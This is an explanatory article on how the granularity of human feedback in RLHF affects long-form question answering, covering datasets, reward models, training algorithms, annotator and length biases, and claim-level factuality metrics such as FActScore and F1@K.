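# Feedback granularity in reinforcement learning from human feedback for long-form question answering

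## Background: long answers and training on human feedback

Long-form question answering is the task of answering questions that need a paragraph or more of explanation. Developers commonly train language models for it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that people would judge well. Usually, an annotator reads two whole answers and picks the better one without saying why. Annotators can also give more detailed feedback, such as marking the third sentence as false or noting that the answer leaves out half of what was asked. Feedback granularity is how detailed the feedback is. It matters more for long answers than for short ones because a paragraph can contain both correct and incorrect statements.

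### Questions that need a paragraph

Answer length alone is a poor way to define long-form question answering. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, point out that one question can have correct answers of different lengths. Two sentences on why the sky is blue may satisfy a child, while a page on the scattering of light may satisfy a physics student. They therefore define the task by its questions, each of which must express one well-defined need for information and call for several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. This excludes requests for personal advice and questions that a yes, a no or a single fact would settle. Annotators who applied the refined definition to a batch of harder examples still reached only moderate agreement (0.55 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for agreement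 by chance).

Much of the research draws its questions from two datasets, ELI5 and ASQA, and they differ in a way that affects everything downstream.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 272,000 open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a small child could follow. About 45% are "why" questions and 27% are "how" questions; a typical one is how jellyfish manage without brains. The answers average 130 words. For 63% of the questions, forum users had upvoted at least one answer besides the top-rated one, which is decent evidence that a question can have several acceptable answers. Researchers still use the dataset; *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) drew more than 10,000 training questions from it.

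*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 6,316 factual questions that have more than one correct answer, depending on how they are read. Each comes with written answers of about 65 words. The paper's running example is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X ruled until the July Revolution of that year, and Louis-Philippe took the throne afterwards. A list of both names would be correct, but a good answer also explains why there are two, for readers who don't know about the revolution. The writers worked from a list of the possible readings, with a short answer to each. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) reports an average of 3.4 different short answers per question.

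That list makes ASQA much easier to grade. Stelmakh and colleagues compared pairs of human answers to the same question using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, and got 49.6 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5. They warn that both ASQA writers had the same list in front of them, which may inflate the ASQA score. Still, the gap is large, and it helps explain why Wu, Hu and colleagues built their data on ASQA for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the founding experiment on finer feedback for long answers.

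### The standard training pipeline

The best-known description of RLHF is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Textbooks still teach the same sequence of steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the canonical pipeline.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with ordinary supervised training. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those responses. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts.

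Next, the model produces several responses to one prompt, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each person four to nine responses at a time because a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses gives 36.

These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The labels only record which response won, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response depends on the difference between the two scores. The reward model then minimises the pairwise loss

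$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, $D$ the set of comparisons, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that squeezes any number into a probability. If the model scores the winner one point above the loser, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the winner one point below it is 1.31.

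The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shift the scores afterwards to make the human-written responses average zero. The formula also has no term for where an error occurs or what kind it is.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the human judges. The language model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the supervised model. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the scores rise. No person labels anything at this stage. The objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

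$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the supervised model from the start of the process. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

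The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses of a certain kind. Its scores for text very different from those responses are close to guesswork, and without the penalty the policy would drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In an early use of the penalty on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people judged only the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

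Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The KL penalty applies at every token, but the reward comes only once. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) treated the reward model's output as a reward for the entire summary. In the standard set-up that Wu and colleagues describe, the last token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

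Three algorithms turn up again and again in this work.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, PPO makes a token more likely when the reward that follows it is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected reward, and the difference between the actual and expected reward is the token's advantage. To prevent destructively large updates, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

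DeepSeek, an AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this model is typically as large as the policy. GRPO instead has the policy generate a group of answers to the same question, and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. However, GRPO often samples far more answers per prompt than PPO does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

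Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if a policy is optimal for the objective above, its implied reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore substitutes this expression into the pairwise loss and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, with the reference model in the expression replacing the explicit KL penalty.

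The choice of algorithm affects how finer feedback can be used. PPO already computes rewards and advantages for each token, so it can use a reward in the middle of an answer without modification. The usual form of GRPO, which *CriticSearch* (2025) writes out, gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whether the token is in a true sentence or a false one. *OR Else* (2026) also cites work that found a bias toward longer responses in GRPO's objective and proposed a correction.

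### Density and aspect

Feedback can be finer than one verdict per answer in two separate ways, density and aspect. Density is how often feedback or reward is given within an answer, which can be after each part of a sentence, after each sentence, or once at the end. An aspect is one quality that is judged separately, such as factuality. Wu and colleagues make the same division but call an aspect an "error category".

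The density of feedback and the number of aspects it covers can vary independently. In a side experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues gave dense feedback on a single aspect by scoring toxicity after every sentence. Jahan and colleagues instead scored whole answers on nine qualities, including coherence, conciseness and the use of examples. If an experiment changes both density and the number of aspects, we cannot tell from that experiment alone which change produced the gain.

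Three aspects dominate the work on long answers:

- *Relevance* is whether each part of the answer bears on the question and does not repeat or digress.
- *Factuality* is whether the claims in the answer have support. The support may have to come from supplied passages, as in the data of Wu and colleagues, or it may come from outside evidence. These are different tests: a true statement that the passages never mention fails the former and can pass the latter.
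- *Completeness* is whether the answer contains the information that the question calls for. Stelmakh and colleagues could make this concrete for ASQA: the answer should contain every valid short answer, in an appropriate context.

### One answer, four kinds of label

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. Here is their model's answer, slightly reworded:

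Earth's atmosphere is a layer of gas that gravity holds in place. Nitrogen is the most common gas in it, followed by oxygen and then carbon dioxide.

The third gas is in fact argon. The table shows what an annotator might record under four schemes. The marked spans follow the original example; the other rows are made up for comparison.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| One preference | Better than a rival answer that mentions only "various gases" |
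| Aspect ratings | Relevance 4 out of 5, factuality 3, completeness 3 |
| Marked spans | Sentence 1: irrelevant. Sentence 4: false. Whole answer: argon missing |
| Checklist | Nitrogen: yes. Oxygen: yes. Argon: no |

The preference is reasonable, but training a reward model on it pushes the model toward scoring this whole text higher, including the claim about carbon dioxide. The ratings show that there is a factual problem but not which sentence has it, while the spans show where it is. A checklist of the points that a good answer to this question should cover catches the missing argon but has no entry for the false claim or the unnecessary opening sentence.

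Annotators also cannot underline missing information, so the completeness label applies to the whole answer, however fine-grained the rest of the scheme is. The aspects are not fully independent, because one mistake can count against two of them. For example, an answer that names carbon dioxide instead of argon loses on both factuality and completeness.

### Precision and recall

Relevance and completeness correspond to an old pair of measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of what the system returned that the user wanted. Recall is the share of what the user wanted that the system returned. For a long answer, roughly:

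$$\text{relevance} \approx \frac{\text{parts of the answer that bear on the question}}{\text{all parts of the answer}}$$

$$\text{completeness} \approx \frac{\text{needed points that the answer contains}}{\text{all needed points}}$$

In the atmosphere answer, three of the four sentences bear on the question, so relevance is 3/4. Two of the three gases are there, so completeness is 2/3. Cutting the answer down to the sentence about nitrogen would raise relevance to 1 but lower completeness to 1/3. Adding a whole encyclopedia article on the atmosphere, which would mention argon, would raise completeness to 1 but sharply lower relevance. A reward for relevance alone therefore favours short answers, and a reward for completeness alone favours long ones. Wu and colleagues offer this as one interpretation of how the two rewards competed in their training runs.

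Factuality, when measured as the share of an answer's claims that have support, is also like precision in that a model can raise it by making fewer claims.

A person can judge relevance from the question and the answer alone, but the denominator of the completeness fraction requires a list of what the answer should have contained. ASQA includes such a list. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* describes one of ASQA's standard metrics, which is plain recall: an answer gets full marks only if every short answer on the list appears in it. ELI5 has no such list, so somebody has to write one for an open "why" question.

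## What one preference label says about a long answer

Much of the appeal of comparing two answers is that it needs no list of required points, but the resulting label discards most of what the annotator noticed. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not at the sides. The first answer named a hormonal cause and an environmental cause, while the second offered a single theory about tension in the scalp. The expert chose the first but pointed out that both had missed genetics. A preference dataset would record only that the first answer beat the second, and the label would be the same if the first had been flawless or the second had been gibberish.

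A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. Still, that bit reflects a person's reaction to the whole answer, including things that no annotation scheme covers.

### WebGPT: detailed marks, one label used

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing passages from the pages it found. They collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. The full procedure took about ten minutes per comparison. Contractors rated the trustworthiness of each answer's sources and marked every claim for relevance and for how well the evidence supported it. They then compared the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, coherence and a few other points, and finally gave a verdict on overall usefulness.

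The contractors judged whether a reliable reference supported a claim or whether the claim was common knowledge. They did not have to establish whether it was true, since independent research would have been slow and subjective.

Nakano and colleagues then trained the reward model on the final verdict alone, merging "much better" with "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other marks, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is only narrow evidence against finer feedback, because the experiment tested whether detailed marks help predict the final verdict, not whether a policy rewarded for those marks would write better answers. The marks were also incomplete, because for most of the project contractors could skip everything except the final verdict in 90% of comparisons.

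A single preference label per comparison was enough to improve the answers. When the largest model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best one, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, to answers by the project's human demonstrators 56%, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69%. Reinforcement learning against the reward model helped less, with people preferring its answers to the starting model's 58% of the time.

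### What experts wrote when they explained their choices

WebGPT contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. Carelessness or lack of knowledge could explain the disagreements, and Xu and colleagues tested how much expertise would help. They hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. These experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers.

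The experts agreed more often, about 80% of the time, but were far from unanimous. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. After reading the justifications, Xu and colleagues concluded that the experts often disagreed because they valued different properties of an answer. Two experts can notice the same faults and still disagree about which is worse. Their preference labels don't show whether they disagreed for this reason or because one of them missed a fault.

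Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of these justifications with 50 optional comments by WebGPT contractors. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and contractors 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness in 12 cases and contractors in 6. Contractors more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which a non-specialist can judge quickly.

These gaps probably overstate the difference between the groups. The experts' form included explicit questions about factual errors and about parts of the question that an answer had ignored. Their justifications also averaged 174 words, against 46 for the contractors, so they had room to mention more factors. The two groups also judged answers to different questions. These differences less easily explain why the most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to understand.

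A single label can have a narrower meaning if annotators work from a reference answer. In *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for evaluation methods, annotators first extracted the key information from a reference, then checked whether each answer contained similar statements. They chose the more informative and complete answer or declared a tie. The resulting label mostly concerns factuality and completeness, but every question needs a reference answer.

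### Predicting preferences from nine qualities

Paragraphs of expert reasoning are too expensive to collect on a large scale. Jahan and colleagues instead tried to infer the reasons for people's choices statistically. They scored answers on nine qualities and checked which scores predicted those choices.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (February 2026) draws on three existing collections. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots, supplied 33,000 conversations. About 17,000 questions came from data compiled by Xu and colleagues. The rest came from SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange that infers preferences from votes. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, despite having had less time to collect votes, it counts as the preferred answer. A language model then removed everything that was not a long-form question, leaving 300,000 questions.

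For the analysis, Jahan and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 5,074 pairs and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers' scores. In symbols, leaving out any constant term:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\,\big[s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is an answer's score on quality $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the regression learns for it. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that a weighted sum of nine scores replaces the neural reward model.

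| Quality | Scoring tool | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Formula based on lexical density | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Yes or no from a language model | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.09 |
| Factuality | VeriScore, which checks an answer's verifiable claims | 0.05 |
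| Specificity | Classifier built for questions about company earnings | 0.04 |
| Grammar | LanguageTool, a grammar checker | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Language model with a scoring prompt | −0.31 |

The regression correctly predicted 68% of preferences on held-out pairs. Three language models that read both answers and picked one (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all since surpassed by newer models) scored 68% to 69%. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine qualities raised its accuracy only from 69.4% to 69.8%. Jahan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the test set was small enough that differences of a point or two mean little.

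The weights seem to imply that people want coherent and complete answers, barely care about truth and dislike relevance. If the scores entered the regression on the 1-to-5 scale that Jahan and colleagues describe for most of them, an answer one point ahead on coherence and level on everything else would win 64% of the time. On the same scale, an answer with a perfect factuality score would beat one with the lowest score only 55% of the time.

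The relevance finding is the least believable. The relevance prompt asks how well the answer covers the question's main points, and the completeness prompt asks whether it addresses all of the question's essential aspects. Scores from such similar prompts will tend to move together. When they do, a regression can estimate their combined effect fairly well but can't reliably divide it between them, so one weight can easily come out too high and the other too low. Here the two weights add up to about 0.10. The paper reports no correlations between the nine scores, so readers can't tell from it how serious this problem is.

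Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score high on relevance and still lose, and that the two answers in a pair may hardly differ in relevance or grammar. The second explanation fits grammar, whose weight is close to zero, better than it fits relevance.

Factuality's tiny weight could mean that voters don't notice false claims, or that VeriScore measures factuality badly, because random errors in a score push its weight toward zero. Jahan and colleagues also ran VeriScore with a smaller, cheaper language model than it originally used, although they say the two models gave highly consistent results.

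Nearly all of the 1.3 million labels are forum votes, since Chatbot Arena and the data from Xu and colleagues together contain only about 50,000 items. Votes make up about 70% of the sample used for the regression. They are a weak substitute for expert judgment. When Xu and colleagues showed experts two Reddit answers to the same question, the experts chose the one with more votes only 62% of the time. In physics the figure was 50%, but the breakdown by field is rough because each field had only ten such pairs.

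### When a model picks the winner

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to make these comparisons. Jahan and colleagues ran several consistency tests on the same three models.

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. All three rates are well below the 25% or more expected from a judge choosing at random.

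Swapping the order of the two answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and Llama 4's by 1.7, and hardly affected GPT-4o's. But overall accuracy can change little even when many verdicts flip, because flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong.

GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs, picking the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter answer in 171. Gemini showed a similar imbalance (248 to 184) and Llama 4 a smaller one (232 to 199). This suggests a bias toward length, but it isn't conclusive. If people in the test set chose the shorter answer more often, even an unbiased judge would wrongly pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

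Small misspellings, such as swapped or missing letters, cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% relative to its original level. Replacing words with synonyms cut it by less than 3%.

### Length, tone and unread endings

Concern about answer length predates the use of models as judges. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO. Its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

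To measure how much of the reward gain came from length alone, one study sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained within bins. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, the figure was 53%, possibly because those answers were already close to the length limit and could not grow much.

They then removed the reward model altogether and rewarded nothing but length:

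$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the length of the answer $y$ and $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens long. Language models simulating human judges preferred answers from the model trained on this reward to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward model.

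Length alone cannot explain this result. The model trained on the length reward wrote answers averaging only 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the text was longer (141 tokens) but won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty played a part during training, because it discourages repetitive filler and so may have pushed the model toward more descriptive writing.

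Human labellers favoured longer answers only slightly, choosing them in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. The reward model's scores followed length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same question. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Trained only on which answer won, the reward model had mostly learned the easiest pattern in the data, which was length. Throughout training, it gave most pairs nearly equal scores, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually followed length.

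A preference for longer answers can also be reasonable. Choosing the longer answer matched the verdicts in Xu and colleagues' expert data 68% of the time, nearly as often as the best automatic metric they tested. But an answer about baldness gets longer whether the writer adds a missing cause or pads it with pleasantries, and a preference label doesn't distinguish between the two.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of each text, and a separate group marked which of ten types of error it contained. Six types helped to predict the overall rating. Refusing to answer mattered most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text mattered much less. This supports the low weight on factuality in *LFQA-HP-1M* without relying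 on an automatic factuality tool.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the annotators' error marks with their own careful checks. The annotators missed more factual errors in assertive text. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without style instructions, although the researchers found fewer. These annotators were already labeling each type of error separately, so finer labels don't remove the bias. Hosking and colleagues also offered preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. That evidence comes from a few models from 2023, so it may become outdated sooner than the finding about human readers.

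Annotators may not read the part that contains the error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read it. The 300 participants compared pairs of chatbot replies that averaged 130 to 140 words, about the length of an ELI5 answer. They rarely skipped the beginning of a reply but skipped more toward the end, especially in the reply they rejected. A false claim in the last sentence is therefore less likely to affect the label than one in the first. The evidence is indirect, since these were everyday chats, and reading through a small moving window is slower than normal and may encourage skipping. People who skipped more didn't disagree with one another more often, but they could all have missed the same ending.

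### The case for a single label

The best argument for overall preferences is that they can reflect qualities nobody thought to list. In the justifications that Xu and colleagues read, ease of understanding decided more choices than any other factor, yet they report that no earlier research on long answers had evaluated it. An annotation scheme limited to relevance, factuality and completeness would miss it too, because an answer can satisfy all three and still confuse a beginner.

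Comparisons also don't require anyone to first define types of error, write instructions for marking them and settle borderline cases. Forum users produced most of the labels in *LFQA-HP-1M* without knowing that they were annotating. This makes large datasets easier to collect, and more data helps. In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

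Labels for separate aspects of an answer may also influence one another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. The text was deliberately irrelevant, but there was no reason for it to contain more false statements than usual. The annotators still rated it lower for factuality, apparently because their poor impression of the whole text affected a label meant to cover only one aspect.

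The last argument concerns trade-offs. If one answer about the atmosphere wrongly names carbon dioxide and another leaves out the third gas, someone has to decide which fault is worse. An annotator who compares the two answers makes that decision, and many such comparisons show how people usually decide. With separate scores, the developer has to choose how much weight each score gets. Xu and colleagues object that an overall score is not meaningful because people value these properties differently. That seems too strong, since their own experts agreed on four pairs out of five. A developer who sets the weights by hand still faces the same problem, because one person's values then replace those of many annotators.

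The more serious difficulty is that annotators' choices may not reflect their own priorities. Nakano and colleagues told contractors to treat unsupported information as the most important consideration. Xu and colleagues later scored the WebGPT data with an automatic metric that checks answers against their evidence. The metric agreed with contractors 69% of the time when they had judged factuality specifically. It agreed with their overall verdicts 50% of the time when one of the answers was human-written and 54% when both came from models, which is close to chance. The metric is crude, but it detected differences in factual support that barely showed in the overall verdicts.

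## Measuring factuality, completeness and relevance separately

An overall verdict can hide differences in factual support, so a developer who cares about factuality, completeness and relevance needs a separate score for each. It is best to choose these scores before training, because afterwards it is tempting to report whichever one went up. The easiest scoring method is to compare the model's wording with that of a human answer, but this barely works for open questions.

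### Why word overlap fails

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, even if other words come between them. On ELI5, researchers score a model's answer against several Reddit answers and keep the highest score.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed that the leaderboard's scores were a poor measure of answer quality. Their system scored 24.4 on the validation questions. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two published systems (16.1 and 18.5). The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers, got 21.2. Yet when volunteers compared that human answer with the system's, they preferred the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties.

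Copying the question raises ROUGE scores because most answers reuse its words, and longer text has more chances to match. As Jahan and colleagues note, ROUGE doesn't detect paraphrases, so a good explanation in unusual words scores badly. Small factual errors barely lower the score, since replacing "argon" with "carbon dioxide" in the atmosphere answer changes only a word or two out of dozens.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

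*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that most later work builds on. The measure splits an answer into claims, finds evidence, judges each claim against the evidence and reports the share of claims that are supported. Choices made at each step affect the score.

Min and colleagues first split text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Splitting suits the biographies they studied, but explanations are harder to split. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, a later tool that applied a similar method to other kinds of text, extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, so the same fact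 could count several times.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state. It uses neighbouring sentences to identify what words like "he" refer to, and skips advice, opinions and analogies. A helpful analogy in an ELI5 answer therefore does not affect the score.

Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer predicting that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting it for jewellery. SAFE extracted the predicted fall but left out the condition. Annotators found that about 13% of the 451 claims they examined were incomplete in a similar way.

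The next choice is what evidence to check claims against. FActScore uses Wikipedia, while VeriScore searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results. Both rely on outside evidence rather than passages supplied with the question. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that current web pages can contradict a model's answer merely because something changed after the model was trained. Counting such answers as errors is fair when measuring whether readers get correct information, but not when measuring how often the model makes things up.

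People or models then judge the claims. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they built an automatic version that retrieves passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each of three systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the human score, though the best variant differed between systems. An accurate average can hide many wrong judgments, so an evaluator that ranks systems correctly may still be unreliable at identifying which sentence is wrong. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model, but its averages were often further off because its errors mostly went in one direction, accepting unsupported facts.

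VeriScore has only two labels, supported and unsupported. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. "Unsupported" therefore usually means that the search found too little evidence, not that the claim is false. For example, the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era may well be true, but no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era.

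The last step is to combine the judgments. For an answer $y$ with a list of facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, FActScore computes

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

and averages this over the prompts that the model answered. Refusals drop out of the average. In the human evaluation of 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, 71.5%.

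These scores combine factuality with relevance. Annotators could label a fact irrelevant instead of checking it, and the published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts count in the denominator. PerplexityAI lost more points for irrelevant facts than for unsupported ones, often because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its factual precision rises from 71.5% to about 85%. About 84% of its facts were relevant to the prompt, and the original score is the product of these two rates.

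Claim lists are less useful for measuring repetition, the other half of relevance. Claim extractors are often designed to avoid duplicates, so an answer that makes the same point three times may look no worse than one that makes it once. Counting repetition requires the original sentences.

### F1@K and the price of brevity

A model can get a high precision score by writing very little. Min and colleagues describe a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but low recall because it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They also found that two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had precision of around 40%, although Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's 46. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside FActScore.

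Wei and colleagues (2024) built length into the score itself. They released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote, along with SAFE and a measure called F1@K. If an answer contains $C$ claims, of which $S$ have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of zero if no claim has support. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Here are two answers to the same question, one short and careful and the other longer with some errors:

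| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5 | 18 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 6 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall with K = 20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| F1@20 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| F1@5 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| F1@100 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The short answer scores higher on precision alone, but the long one scores far higher on F1@20. With F1@$K$, the short answer scores higher when $K$ is 6 or less, and the long one does when $K$ is 7 or more. Choosing $K$ therefore means deciding how heavily to penalise an answer for being short.

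As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$. Adding another claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1. For the short answer above, that threshold is 20%, so even a guess with a 25% chance of being supported would improve the expected score. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, further claims can help only by raising precision.

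Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of prompt, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. This gave 32 for LongFact, 21 for ELI5 and 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison can therefore raise $K$ and lower the other models' scores. Length can also have a large effect. One version of GPT-3.5, which wrote about 9 sentences per response, scored 42.8 on ELI5, while another, which wrote about 16, scored 62.9. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to recall, and say it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

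*FactAlign* (2024) uses $K = 100$ on LongFact. A high $K$ makes sense there because, following SAFE, it adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to each prompt. It would make little sense for someone who wants a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. A developer should fix $K$ to suit the questions before training and show whether the result holds at a lower value.

### Completeness needs a list

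Even with a sensible $K$, counting supported claims doesn't measure completeness. An answer that makes twenty true claims about nitrogen but never mentions oxygen or argon gets a perfect F1@20 on the question about the three most common gases. Liu and colleagues add that a fixed $K$ can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones.

Measuring completeness requires a list of the facts an answer should include. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that even with this list, it isn't always simple to decide whether an answer covers a fact, because two or three statements may together imply a fact that none of them implies alone.

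On ASQA, which has such a list, the plain recall metric only checks whether the short answers appear in the text. An answer that names both Charles X and Louis-Philippe but swaps the order of their reigns would pass. Stelmakh and colleagues' other metric, Disambig-F1, is stricter. A separate question-answering model tries to extract from the long answer a short answer to each specific version of the question, such as who ruled France after the July Revolution. Their overall score combines Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is less of a problem here than on ELI5 because ASQA's human answers resemble each other more.

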